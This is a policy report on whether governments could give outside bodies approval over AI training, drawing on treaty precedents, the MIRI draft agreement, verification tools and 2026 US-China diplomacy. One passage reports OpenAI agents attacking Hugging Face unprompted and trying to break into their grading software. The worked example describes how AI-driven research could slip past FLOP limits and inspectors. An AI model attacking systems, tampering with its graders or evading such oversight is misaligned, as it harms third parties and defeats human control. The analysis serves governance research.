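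Several of the ten arrangements also fit this pattern. The Iran deal allowed close inspection of civilian nuclear plants but not of the military bases where bomb-related explosives tests reportedly took place. Managed access made the Chemical Weapons Convention tolerable to the United States, which saw no equivalent for biological laboratories. The 1963 test ban and the Montreal Protocol needed no inspectors because outsiders could measure radioactive fallout and ozone-depleting gases.

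The smallpox rules are an exception, since nobody can see an experiment from outside and the inspectors rarely watch one. Perhaps neither government thought the other could gain much by cheating. The 1996 test ban is harder to explain, because the Senate refused it even though its monitoring network works well and its rules protect secrets. Coe and Vaynman could reply that senators thought the chance of detecting a small test was too low. But nobody can measure the chance of detection a government needs, or the chance it considers safe, except by asking what its officials feared, so the theory can explain almost any refusal after the fact.

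The model also implies that if inspection revealed nothing except cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. This assumes that the rival withdraws its reward from a state caught cheating. Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration in 1992, but two years later the United States offered it fuel oil and two reactors.

### A scarce input

A government that controls a scarce input has leverage even over an unwilling customer. Washington could limit Japan's reprocessing because the United States supplied nearly all of the West's enriched uranium. Governments could control CFCs through a handful of companies, and the WHO could concentrate on two laboratories once the others had given up their smallpox virus.

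The need for a scarce material doesn't explain every case. The limits on West German warships didn't rely on one, and the Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan although everybody needed uranium to make a bomb. The Soviet Union could mine its own uranium, whereas Japan had to buy enriched fuel. Leverage from controlling a material can also disappear. France replaced the United States as fuel supplier to India's Tarapur power station, and scientists have since made a relative of smallpox from mail-order DNA.

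### Rewards and penalties

Many international problems resemble the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody cheated. Barrett argues that because no authority can enforce bargains between countries, as courts can within a country, a treaty has to enforce itself. Each member must do better by staying and complying than by leaving or cheating, given how the others will respond.

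The worst a member can credibly do is behave as if it had never joined, so if the others would punish outsiders severely enough to make joining worthwhile, the same threat will deter lesser breaches. But punishment usually also hurts those who impose it, and it must be heavier the more a country gains by cheating. Barrett concludes that cooperation is often hardest where it would bring the largest gains.

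The Montreal Protocol largely solved the problem of enforcement by banning trade in the listed chemicals with non-members. Members had an interest in carrying out this threat because production would otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty. When Russia threatened to break the limits, an implied threat of trade restrictions was enough. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases, had no enforcement measure as strong, and the United States never ratified it. Barrett thinks its negotiators should have worked out what they could enforce before they negotiated targets. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) warned that strong trade restrictions might not be credible in a climate treaty.

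The number of countries also matters. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found, using two mathematical models, that such treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource. Neighbours in a small group deal with one another often and can return favours or retaliate, which may help explain why Argentina and Brazil, and the members of Euratom, accepted one another's inspectors.

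Rewards and penalties explain many of the decisions to join or refuse. West Germany got its sovereignty and a place in NATO, Iran got relief from sanctions, and the United States avoided losing trade and a council seat by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States faced very little penalty for staying out of the test ban or the biological weapons protocol. The Baruch Plan proposed severe penalties, but it was hard to believe they would be carried out.

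These conditions are less good at explaining which states keep accepting inspections. North Korea left the NPT although it was already poor and isolated, and Iran did not readmit inspectors to the bombed plants after UN sanctions returned in 2025.

### Exemptions for the strongest states

Powerful states often write advantages for themselves into the rules. In "(Re)discovering the continent", the opening chapter of *The Continent of International Law*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that such states may take weighted votes or impose monitoring on the other side alone. The NPT, the Iran deal, the American fuel agreements and the limits on West German arms all treated the stronger side better. The test ban offered powerful states no exemption, and the US Senate rejected it.

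The strongest states seem to insist on an exemption mainly when they want to keep the weapon in question. The CWC and the Montreal Protocol bind strong and weak members alike, and the smallpox rules mainly constrain the United States and Russia. Exemptions also drive some countries away, as when India stayed out of the NPT.

### An easy exit

Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016), she reports that 70% of them have a withdrawal clause and 19% have an escape clause, which lets a member set aside an obligation in some circumstances without leaving the agreement. Only 13 have no withdrawal clause, escape clause or expiry date.

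She argues that escape clauses keep agreements stable because governments design them to prevent abuse. Some require other members' approval, as the critical-use exemptions for methyl bromide did.

*Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) argues that a fixed term can also make a promise more credible. Its example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which divided export quotas among producers. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers were growing fast and wanted flexibility. All of them could accept quotas for a limited time because they knew they would renegotiate. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in the 1962 agreement to 30.8% in the 1983 one.

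The same reasoning applies to the NPT, which had an initial term of 25 years, and the Iran deal, whose main limits were set to expire. West Germany is the clearest exception, since it accepted limits it could not leave for 50 years. It got a lot in return, and the allies could relax the conventional limits without ending the treaty.

But easy exit also makes agreements weaker. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) presents an economic model in which governments choose less ambitious cooperation when a partner might leave. The American departures from the Iran deal and the WHO show how quickly a new president can undo an arrangement.

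The NPT makes withdrawal fairly easy, requiring only three months' notice. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that even four months is only at the 28th percentile among 86 agreements that Koremenos studied with Allison Nau. None of the treaties in Finke's own survey sets out conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose.

### The limits of ten famous cases

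Seven conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, so ten cases cannot show which conditions matter. West Germany in 1954 had powerful protectors, a large reward and a veto that its allies did not share. Any one of these might have been enough, or West Germany might have needed all three. The cases also aren't independent, because the United States took part in all ten and the deadline for the test ban came out of a bargain over extending the NPT.

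The cases in this report are famous, usually because of a crisis or a long public quarrel. Koremenos estimates that nearly 200,000 international agreements and updates are in force, and most people have heard of very few. Her random sample avoids this bias but includes only agreements that governments concluded, so it can show how concluded treaties differ but not why other proposals failed. The Baruch Plan and the biological protocol help fill that gap, but only for proposals that reached serious negotiation. Officials must also have dropped many ideas privately because they expected a refusal.

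Coe and Vaynman deliberately chose cases from different periods and with different weapons. They report that the arms races in their three settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the cases are important, but not how much of the spending resulted from the trade-off they describe. Some negotiations in those settings may also have failed for other reasons.

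The list of conditions may also be incomplete. Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues, according to New Books Network's summary, that uncertainty from political change at home, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. Iran's 2013 election fits this argument, as does the Soviet acceptance of chemical inspections in 1987, two years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. New leaders can also end agreements, as President Trump did with the Iran deal.

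That no strong state among the ten let outsiders refuse a weapon it wanted is therefore suggestive, but one little-known treaty could contradict it.

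## What an outside body could see and stop in AI successor training

No government has negotiated a treaty that gives foreigners a veto over AI training, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has drafted one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress towards AI far better than people at every mental task until somebody knows how to make it safe. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades, and concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Their draft is still useful because it specifies who would approve a training run and what they would have to see first.

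### A veto for Washington and Beijing

The draft measures a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train the model.

| Size of training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance and written approval |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |

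The ban on further training of an existing model starts at 10²³ FLOP. These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

Under the draft, a government seeking approval for a training run must give inspectors access to all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the total FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the data centre, must then approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes. The draft sets no deadline, so the run stays forbidden if either inspector never answers.

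The United States and China would also run the Executive Council, which other countries could join later. The Council would act only by consensus, and each member could overturn the decisions of the treaty's technical staff. The director-general could change the FLOP limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

The draft borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless members vote to stop it. The draft instead requires its Council to approve each inspection by consensus, and nothing in the text stops the accused country from voting. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of itself. Each would then have to rely on its own intelligence services to monitor the other, which the draft encourages.

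The draft also forbids research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Without this ban, developers could get round the FLOP limits by finding more efficient methods. Inspectors would interview researchers and keep track of where they work, and American and Chinese auditors would be based inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this monitoring is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff.

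Successor training would therefore mostly be banned outright. A company could ask to train a new model with approved techniques, but not with a better method that its existing AI had discovered. A treaty that allowed such training with foreign consent would need different rules, and nobody has drafted those in as much detail.

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, suggested thresholds for research activities that pose severe risks as a starting point. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already asked the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research. Companies that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computers to safety research or to putting existing AI to use. These thresholds would fit successor training better than FLOP limits do, but outsiders would find them harder to check. IFP proposes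 that the United States and China develop guidelines together, but not that either get a veto.

### Three ways to check a claim

In November 2026 twelve American, Chinese and other authors published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how the two countries could check each other's promises about AI. They first turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims, then discuss three complementary approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They don't propose a veto, and they caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

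Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives examples of claims an outside body might verify. A company might promise that certain chips will only run finished models, not train new ones, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, so it has an interest in the field's success.

The main tools that researchers have described fit the three approaches roughly as follows.

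| Approach | Tool | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers | In use in other fields |
| Oversight | Satellite images and electricity records | In use, but they show buildings and power, not the purpose of a computation |
| Oversight | A trusted AI that reads secret files, reports only whether there is a breach, then erases its memory | Proposed |
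| Proof | Re-running a sample of the declared work to see if the results match | Pilot under construction |
| Proof | Cryptographic proof that a result came from the agreed code | Works for small computations, too slow for large training runs |
| Infrastructure | Chips that encrypt their work and certify what software they are running | On sale, but suitable only for less sensitive work |
| Infrastructure | Meters on power lines and network cables | Under test |
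| Infrastructure | Chips that stop working unless outsiders renew a licence | Proposed |

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an inspector standing next to a computer learns essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. The UN secretary-general's scientific advisers argue in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) that companies' own reports can't replace outside checks.

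Estimates of how soon verification tools could be ready differ. IFP counts barely 50 people working on technical verification worldwide, even by optimistic measures, and says most of the promising technologies lack a working prototype. It concludes that an agreement made now would probably need large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives a more hopeful assessment. It argues that many agreements are verifiable without speculative technology, some on existing hardware and others only after major investment.

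Both can be right, because some claims are much easier to check than others. An inspector can confirm today that a data centre is switched off, but it is far harder to confirm that a running data centre is not helping to design a new model.

### Large computers are visible, their purpose is not

The MIRI draft would require monitoring of every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate how easily outsiders could find clusters of different sizes and how fast each could train a model. The power figures below assume 700 watts per chip and leave out cooling and other equipment.

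| H100 chips | Power for the chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Can outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Easily |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably |
| 1,000 | 0.7 MW | 3 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 70 kW | 28 hours | 4 months | With difficulty |
| 16 | 11 kW | 7 days | 2 years | Hardest of all |

A cluster of 1,000 chips could escape notice and still reach the forbidden level in 12 days. The host government could find it much more easily, using sales records, reporting laws and the police. But if the government were hiding the cluster, other countries would depend on satellites, spies and whistleblowers.

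Outsiders who find a data centre still need to know what it is doing. With 2025 methods, training required much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did. Inspectors could therefore allow only slow cables, which would let a company serve customers but not train a large model.

This helps less with successor training, because AI agents that design experiments and write code are finished models in use. On a power meter, an agent improving a training method would probably look much like one fixing a customer's software. The draft acknowledged this problem in August 2025, but judged that existing AI did not obviously seem capable enough for such work to matter much. A year later, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development.

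### Scarce chips, falling requirements

AI chips depend on very few companies. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate production of the specialized memory the chips use. China is building its own supply chain and already makes some notable AI chips.

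Under the draft, each new chip would be tracked from the factory to a registered data centre. Countries would have 120 days to register their existing clusters and would then update the list every 90 days. They would also need approval to move AI chips, even within their own borders.

Tracking new chips wouldn't find those already in private hands. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 H100s, gathered in one place, could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in three hours.

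The amount of computation needed to reach a given level of ability is also falling, by about two thirds a year on past trends. After *t* years at that rate, a model that once needed 10²⁴ FLOP would need only

10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ FLOP

If the computation needed to match a given model falls threefold each year, then after about 4.2 years, matching a model now at the forbidden line of 10²⁴ operations would take only 10²², where the duty to report begins. A company could then train an equally capable model in a week on 16 chips without asking permission. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the computation needed by a factor of seven on its own.

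*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which also calls for a way to pause AI development, suggests that experts regularly lower the limit on computation, based on tests comparing new models' abilities with the computation used. This would work if efficiency improved slowly and in public, but experts who never saw a laboratory's best methods would set the limit too high. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this risk already exists.

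Al Ramiah and colleagues also favour chips that need regular licences to keep working. A country that left the treaty would then lose the use of its chips unless others kept renewing the licences. They admit that such hardware isn't ready to deploy. A 2024 estimate was that secure mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, and Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress over the following year.

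### What the inspectors would have to read

The draft would give inspectors access to nearly everything an AI company wants to keep secret. They would read the training code and data before a run, and during the run they could ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves). Auditors enforcing the research ban would probably also need to see research plans and logs.

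The safeguards resemble managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Staff supervise the inspectors and log what they look at, and inspectors may not remove storage devices. Sensitive sites can use more automatic monitoring and admit fewer foreign visitors.

Chemical inspectors can usually do their work without seeing the recipe, but AI inspectors would have to check the training methods themselves. A good idea about training may take only a few lines of code, so an inspector could memorize it. The draft increases the risk of leaks by requiring the technical staff to pass all the information they receive, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments, which are the most likely to want a rival's methods.

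Companies would lose much more secret information under a treaty that allowed successor training than under a complete research ban. Every request for approval to train might contain a valuable new method, whereas a ban would limit companies to techniques already on the approved list.

Cryptography could reduce the problem. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, explains that one side can run agreed code on its private data and prove to the other that the result is genuine without revealing the data. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, by Dong at Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly argues that modern cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Scholars in both countries take the idea seriously. But such a proof shows only that a company ran the agreed code, so somebody still has to read the code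 and judge whether it is safe.

Each side would also have to trust the equipment. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) warns that a country could hide a backdoor for spying in equipment the two build together, but still argues that verification is one of the more suitable subjects for joint research between rivals. Lucid Computing, an American startup, is letting a government-funded team attack its monitoring equipment on racks of H100s and publish the results, including failures. That is a sensible way to build trust, though Chinese officials would probably want to run their own attacks.

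### One request, from filing to decision

Imagine that an American company wants to train a new model under the MIRI rules. It will have 20 billion parameters (another word for weights), and the company will train it on 4 trillion tokens, which are pieces of text slightly shorter than a word on average. A common rule of thumb gives the computation:

6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹²) = 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

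This is about half the ceiling, so the company needs approval. On 1,000 H100s the run would take less than six days.

The first failure comes before the company files anything. Over the previous months, its AI agents have tested 200 changes to the training method, using 5 × 10²¹ FLOP for each and 10²⁴ FLOP in total. No single test was large enough to need reporting. The company has almost certainly broken the research ban, and arguably the FLOP limits too, because the draft counts a large search for better settings as training. But the draft relies heavily on interviews and whistleblowers to catch such violations, and the agents did most of the work with few people watching.

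Once the company files its request, the two inspectors can check the code with today's tools. However, a short change written by an AI may be hard to spot in a very large program, and its effect may be even harder to understand. The inspectors can't read all the training data, which would take one person more than 20,000 years at 250 words a minute. They can search it by computer or read samples, but neither method reliably shows which skills the new model will learn from it.

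If the company's current model wrote a quarter of that text, the computation it used would not count towards the limit, because the draft counts only computation that adjusts a model's parameters. The current model could pass on much of its ability this way, and the FLOP estimate would not show it.

The inspectors must then judge the run's safety without knowing what the model will be able to do. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit abilities directly but chose computation as a substitute, so the inspectors rule on the run's size and technique. If the Chinese inspector has doubts, or wants to slow an American competitor, he can decline to sign. Washington could complain to the Executive Council, where China has a veto.

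Suppose both sign. The company could still run something other than what they approved. To check, inspectors could divide the run into 10,000 parts and repeat 100 of them, chosen at random, on computers they trust. This would add about 1% to the cost. If the company had altered 1% of the parts, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If it had altered 3%, the chance would be about 95%. Amodo is building a pilot of such a system on one rack of Nvidia chips. Large computations rarely repeat exactly because of small rounding differences, which the checkers would have to tell from cheating. The method also can't detect work on undeclared computers.

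On the third day, the technical staff test a checkpoint, find it unexpectedly good at AI research, and order a pause. Inspectors on site can confirm that the machines have stopped, but they cannot shut them down remotely. The staff would also have had to run the tests within hours. If the tests had found nothing, the model might still have had dangerous abilities that nobody thought to test for.

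The problem also continues after approval. The finished model's weights would take up about 40 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a phone. Anyone with a copy could train it further on 16 chips for a week without reaching the reporting threshold. The company could also use the model to design its successor. The draft would forbid this, but no existing tool would let inspectors reliably detect it.

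## What governments would gain and lose by accepting outside approval of AI training

Even perfect inspection tools would not give outsiders a veto over AI training unless governments agreed to one. By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had publicly proposed such a veto. Their talks were about warnings and testing methods, and they were still competing to build the most capable models.

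### Where things stand in December 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month President Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met at the White House and agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. They also set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI.

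US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the dialogue with Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in control of them, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not suggest that either side would approve the other's models.

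It isn't publicly clear whether the dialogue has held a separate session since then. Trump and Xi talked for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called on both countries to always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, and it covers how armies use AI, not how companies train it.

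| Arrangement | What it provides | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| US-China incident channel | Warnings of serious incidents | Any right to check or stop the other side's work |
| US-China dialogue | Exchanges on testing and human control | Agreed limits |
| Military understanding | People take part in major military decisions | A written text or monitoring |
| White House accord | Six companies promise internal controls and outside auditors | Legal force |
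| China's AI safety framework | Names self-improvement as a risk | Binding rules |
| Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" | Would let independent experts check developers | Agreement from other governments, and a veto |

Trump signed the White House accord on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported at the time that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, so a company can withdraw without notice.

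### What a refusal would cost

Governments have most readily given up what they no longer needed, but both governments expect the largest gains from AI to come from models that do not exist yet.

Trump told a reporter in November that he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Anthropic went public that month at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and its investors are presumably counting on better models. Anthropic's chief, Dario Amodei, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people would die waiting for those cures during a long delay.

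A body that could refuse a general-purpose model could also block its military uses. In September the American defence chief, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. In the earlier cases, none of the strongest states let outsiders veto a weapon it wanted.

A short delay is much cheaper than a ban, because a company can keep selling its existing models. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend). But Anthropic decided whether, why and for how long to delay, and it would control none of these decisions under a foreign veto.

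The United States and China would also lose different things. A complete halt would suit the United States because it would preserve its lead, while a mutual veto would suit China because it could delay American training. Most other countries train no leading models, so they would give up little and gain a say over a danger they share.

### Fear of the technology and fear of the rival

During a test in July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. They also tried to break into the software that graded their work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet. He also wrote that AI had been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to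 build its own successors.

The British government has reached a similar view. Its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though this was highly uncertain. It also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety methods would work for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

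Rivals share an interest in avoiding an accident, but their fear of each other makes it harder to act on. Bessent said AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead. So the incidents that persuade Amodei to slow down give Bessent a reason to keep going.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on these beliefs. Two governments each choose between racing and accepting the other's veto. In a race the winner gets 100 points and the loser 20, while two governments that both hold back get 60 each. A government that races in secret while the other holds back wins nine times out of ten. But racing also carries a probability *d* of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. With no inspection at all, cheating is worth on average

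(1 − d) × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20) = 92 × (1 − d)

Cheating is worth less than 60 points only if *d*, the risk of disaster, is above about 35%. If winning matters less, so that the winner gets 70 points and the loser 50, cheating is worth 68 × (1 − *d*), and a 12% risk of disaster is enough to deter it.

"Whoever wins SI wins," Trump told reporters on 20 November, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). A president who believes this would have to be very afraid of the technology before he trusted a rival without inspection, much more afraid than one who thinks the country in second place would do almost as well.

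### How far the chip lever reaches

The United States has used its control of nuclear fuel to win a say over other countries' plants, and might use AI chips the same way. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is the H200, a second-tier model. On 16 November the Commerce Department also restricted their remote use of advanced chips, including chips they rent in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

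Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because China is building its own supply, though he thinks China is probably many years behind (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump acknowledged that China will develop its own chips if the United States won't sell them. American restrictions on nuclear fuel similarly led India to turn to France. Export controls can slow China for some years, but they also give it a reason to stop relying on American chips.

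A second difficulty is that Washington wants to keep the best chips from China whatever China agrees to, whereas Japan could at least ask for more enriched uranium as part of the Tokai settlement. Amodei recommends coordinating with Beijing on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, describes the American aim as managing risks together while keeping the technological advantage. If China expects the same restrictions with or without an agreement, the restrictions give it no reason to sign one.

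Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who covers AI risk, argues that stricter controls and a crackdown on smuggling would strengthen America's position if it ever sought a treaty (Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). That makes sense if a future president is willing to relax the controls in return for Chinese concessions, which nobody in the administration has offered to do so far.

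In practice, chip supply also gives leverage only to the United States. Smaller countries that depend on American chips might accept an American veto over how they use them, as Japan did with nuclear fuel. But no rival can cut off the United States' supply. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory, because they supply the machines and factories Nvidia relies on, but both depend on the United States for their defence.

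### What a government can promise for its companies

Only a handful of companies would need regulating, as with CFCs. A government still needs a law to hold them to its international promises, and American courts have been strict about requiring one.

A president who promised Beijing that an American training run would stop would probably need authority from Congress to enforce that promise. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without such authority. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice did not bind Texas, because Congress had not made such judgments part of American law, and that the president could not do so alone. The methyl bromide ruling of 2006 was similar, but concerned decisions by treaty members.

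Courts may also read a vague law narrowly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a neighbour's car door and mailbox. Prosecutors had charged her under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the Court found that Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover such a local crime. An AI law would therefore have to spell out which training needs approval. Companies might still argue that writing and training software is protected speech, and the courts have not settled how far that protection goes.

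Companies can't easily solve the problem among themselves either. Competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, which forbids many agreements to limit output. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises companies on this risk, and Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination would need government support.

The Chinese government can pressure its companies more directly. But China has fewer independent courts and newspapers to expose a broken promise, so other countries would find it harder to tell whether it had kept its word.

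### An inspectorate now

The most ambitious proposals are for an international agency. Sam Altman suggested one like the IAEA in 2023, and researchers such as Al Ramiah and colleagues want a global regime for computing power. Britain's government comes closest to these proposals. Burnham wants the G20 to sign a Manchester Compact when Britain hosts its summit in November 2027. One of his four principles is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain is also offering other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute.

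The nuclear precedent gives governments a good reason to set up an AI inspection agency early, even with weak powers. The IAEA already had trained staff and working methods when the NPT widened inspections in 1970. An AI agency that began with voluntary visits might likewise be ready if a disaster made governments willing to give it more power. If governments waited, they would have to invent the methods during a crisis.

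But the IAEA grew because both superpowers wanted it to inspect other countries, whereas an AI agency would mainly inspect the United States and China. Either country can also block the compact, because the G20 works by consensus. Trump vowed in 2026 to oppose any "globalist regulation" of AI. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait until the 2027 summit to act. The American government's own AI testing centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

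### Matching rules in Washington and Beijing

Bessent and He's dialogue begins a smaller approach, in which the two governments talk and each regulates its own companies. The Institute for Progress wants the governments to write guidelines together, and Amodei's plan ends with coordination between democracies and China. Trump said after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. His statement falls well short of a commitment to matching limits on training, but it goes further than his earlier claim that AI needs no guardrail except a strong president.

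American and Russian officials have run such channels for decades. Their nuclear risk reduction centres work around the clock, and on 11 September 2001 they helped reassure Moscow that American forces on alert were not preparing to attack Russia. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, the two countries still use a range of these arrangements, although New START, their last treaty limiting long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. China has barely any such agreements with the United States, but it voluntarily warned Washington before missile tests in 2024 and 2026, which suggests it accepts notification more easily than limits.

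Matching national rules would avoid most of the problems of a veto. Neither government would have to show its companies' methods to the other or let a foreign official approve a training run. If one stopped enforcing its rules, the other could stop too.

The weakness is that each side has to trust the other's enforcement. In 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev announced that they would withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections. Both countries then removed thousands, but the United States could never confirm that Russia had carried out all its promises. That uncertainty was tolerable because stored warheads change little from year to year, whereas a secret training run could matter within months.

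### National approval only

Amodei's detailed proposals are for American law. His plan would require companies to assess risks before training a new leading model, and would let the government block training for unacceptable risk after a defined procedure, according to a summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that a company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. This is the closest the head of a leading AI company has come to proposing a veto on successor training, but the US government would hold that veto.

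He compares the outside evaluators he wants inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place in some banks. Nuclear reactors are another precedent, since American companies need a licence from their own government to build one but don't need foreign consent. American courts could enforce a similar system for AI, and Chinese officials would learn nothing from it. It might also be a necessary first step toward an international agreement, because a government can't credibly promise another country that it will stop a training run if it lacks the power to do so at home.

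Hot Air, a conservative blog, calls the plan self-serving and argues that many of the likely auditors have financial or personal ties to Anthropic. The WHO's smallpox committee faced a similar complaint, and as in that case, a public body without such ties could make the final decision. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders instead want to ban superintelligent AI outright, and Casar says that slowing down is not enough.

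The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan but asks who would judge the companies' risk reports. He also notes that AI companies haven't given their evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because they want to protect their trade secrets. If companies are reluctant to show these secrets to evaluators they invited, they would resist foreign inspectors much more strongly.

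National approval faces political obstacles as well. After the November elections, Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin. Even with all their votes, an AI law would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster (a minority's power to delay a vote). Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and 40 in the House. Polls suggest this is not hopeless in the long run, since four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. However, Congress can't negotiate a treaty without the president's cooperation.

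### No approval at all

Trump and Bessent reject outside control mainly because they think the United States must win. "We must stay ahead," Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting. The case against a veto is strongest if China would cheat, because then only the United States would be holding back.

The biological weapons ban is the best precedent for this view. The Soviet Union helped write the convention, joined it in 1975, and went on to build a secret weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. The United States objected in 2001 that inspectors can't tell a weapons laboratory from a harmless one, and the same objection applies to data centres full of AI agents.

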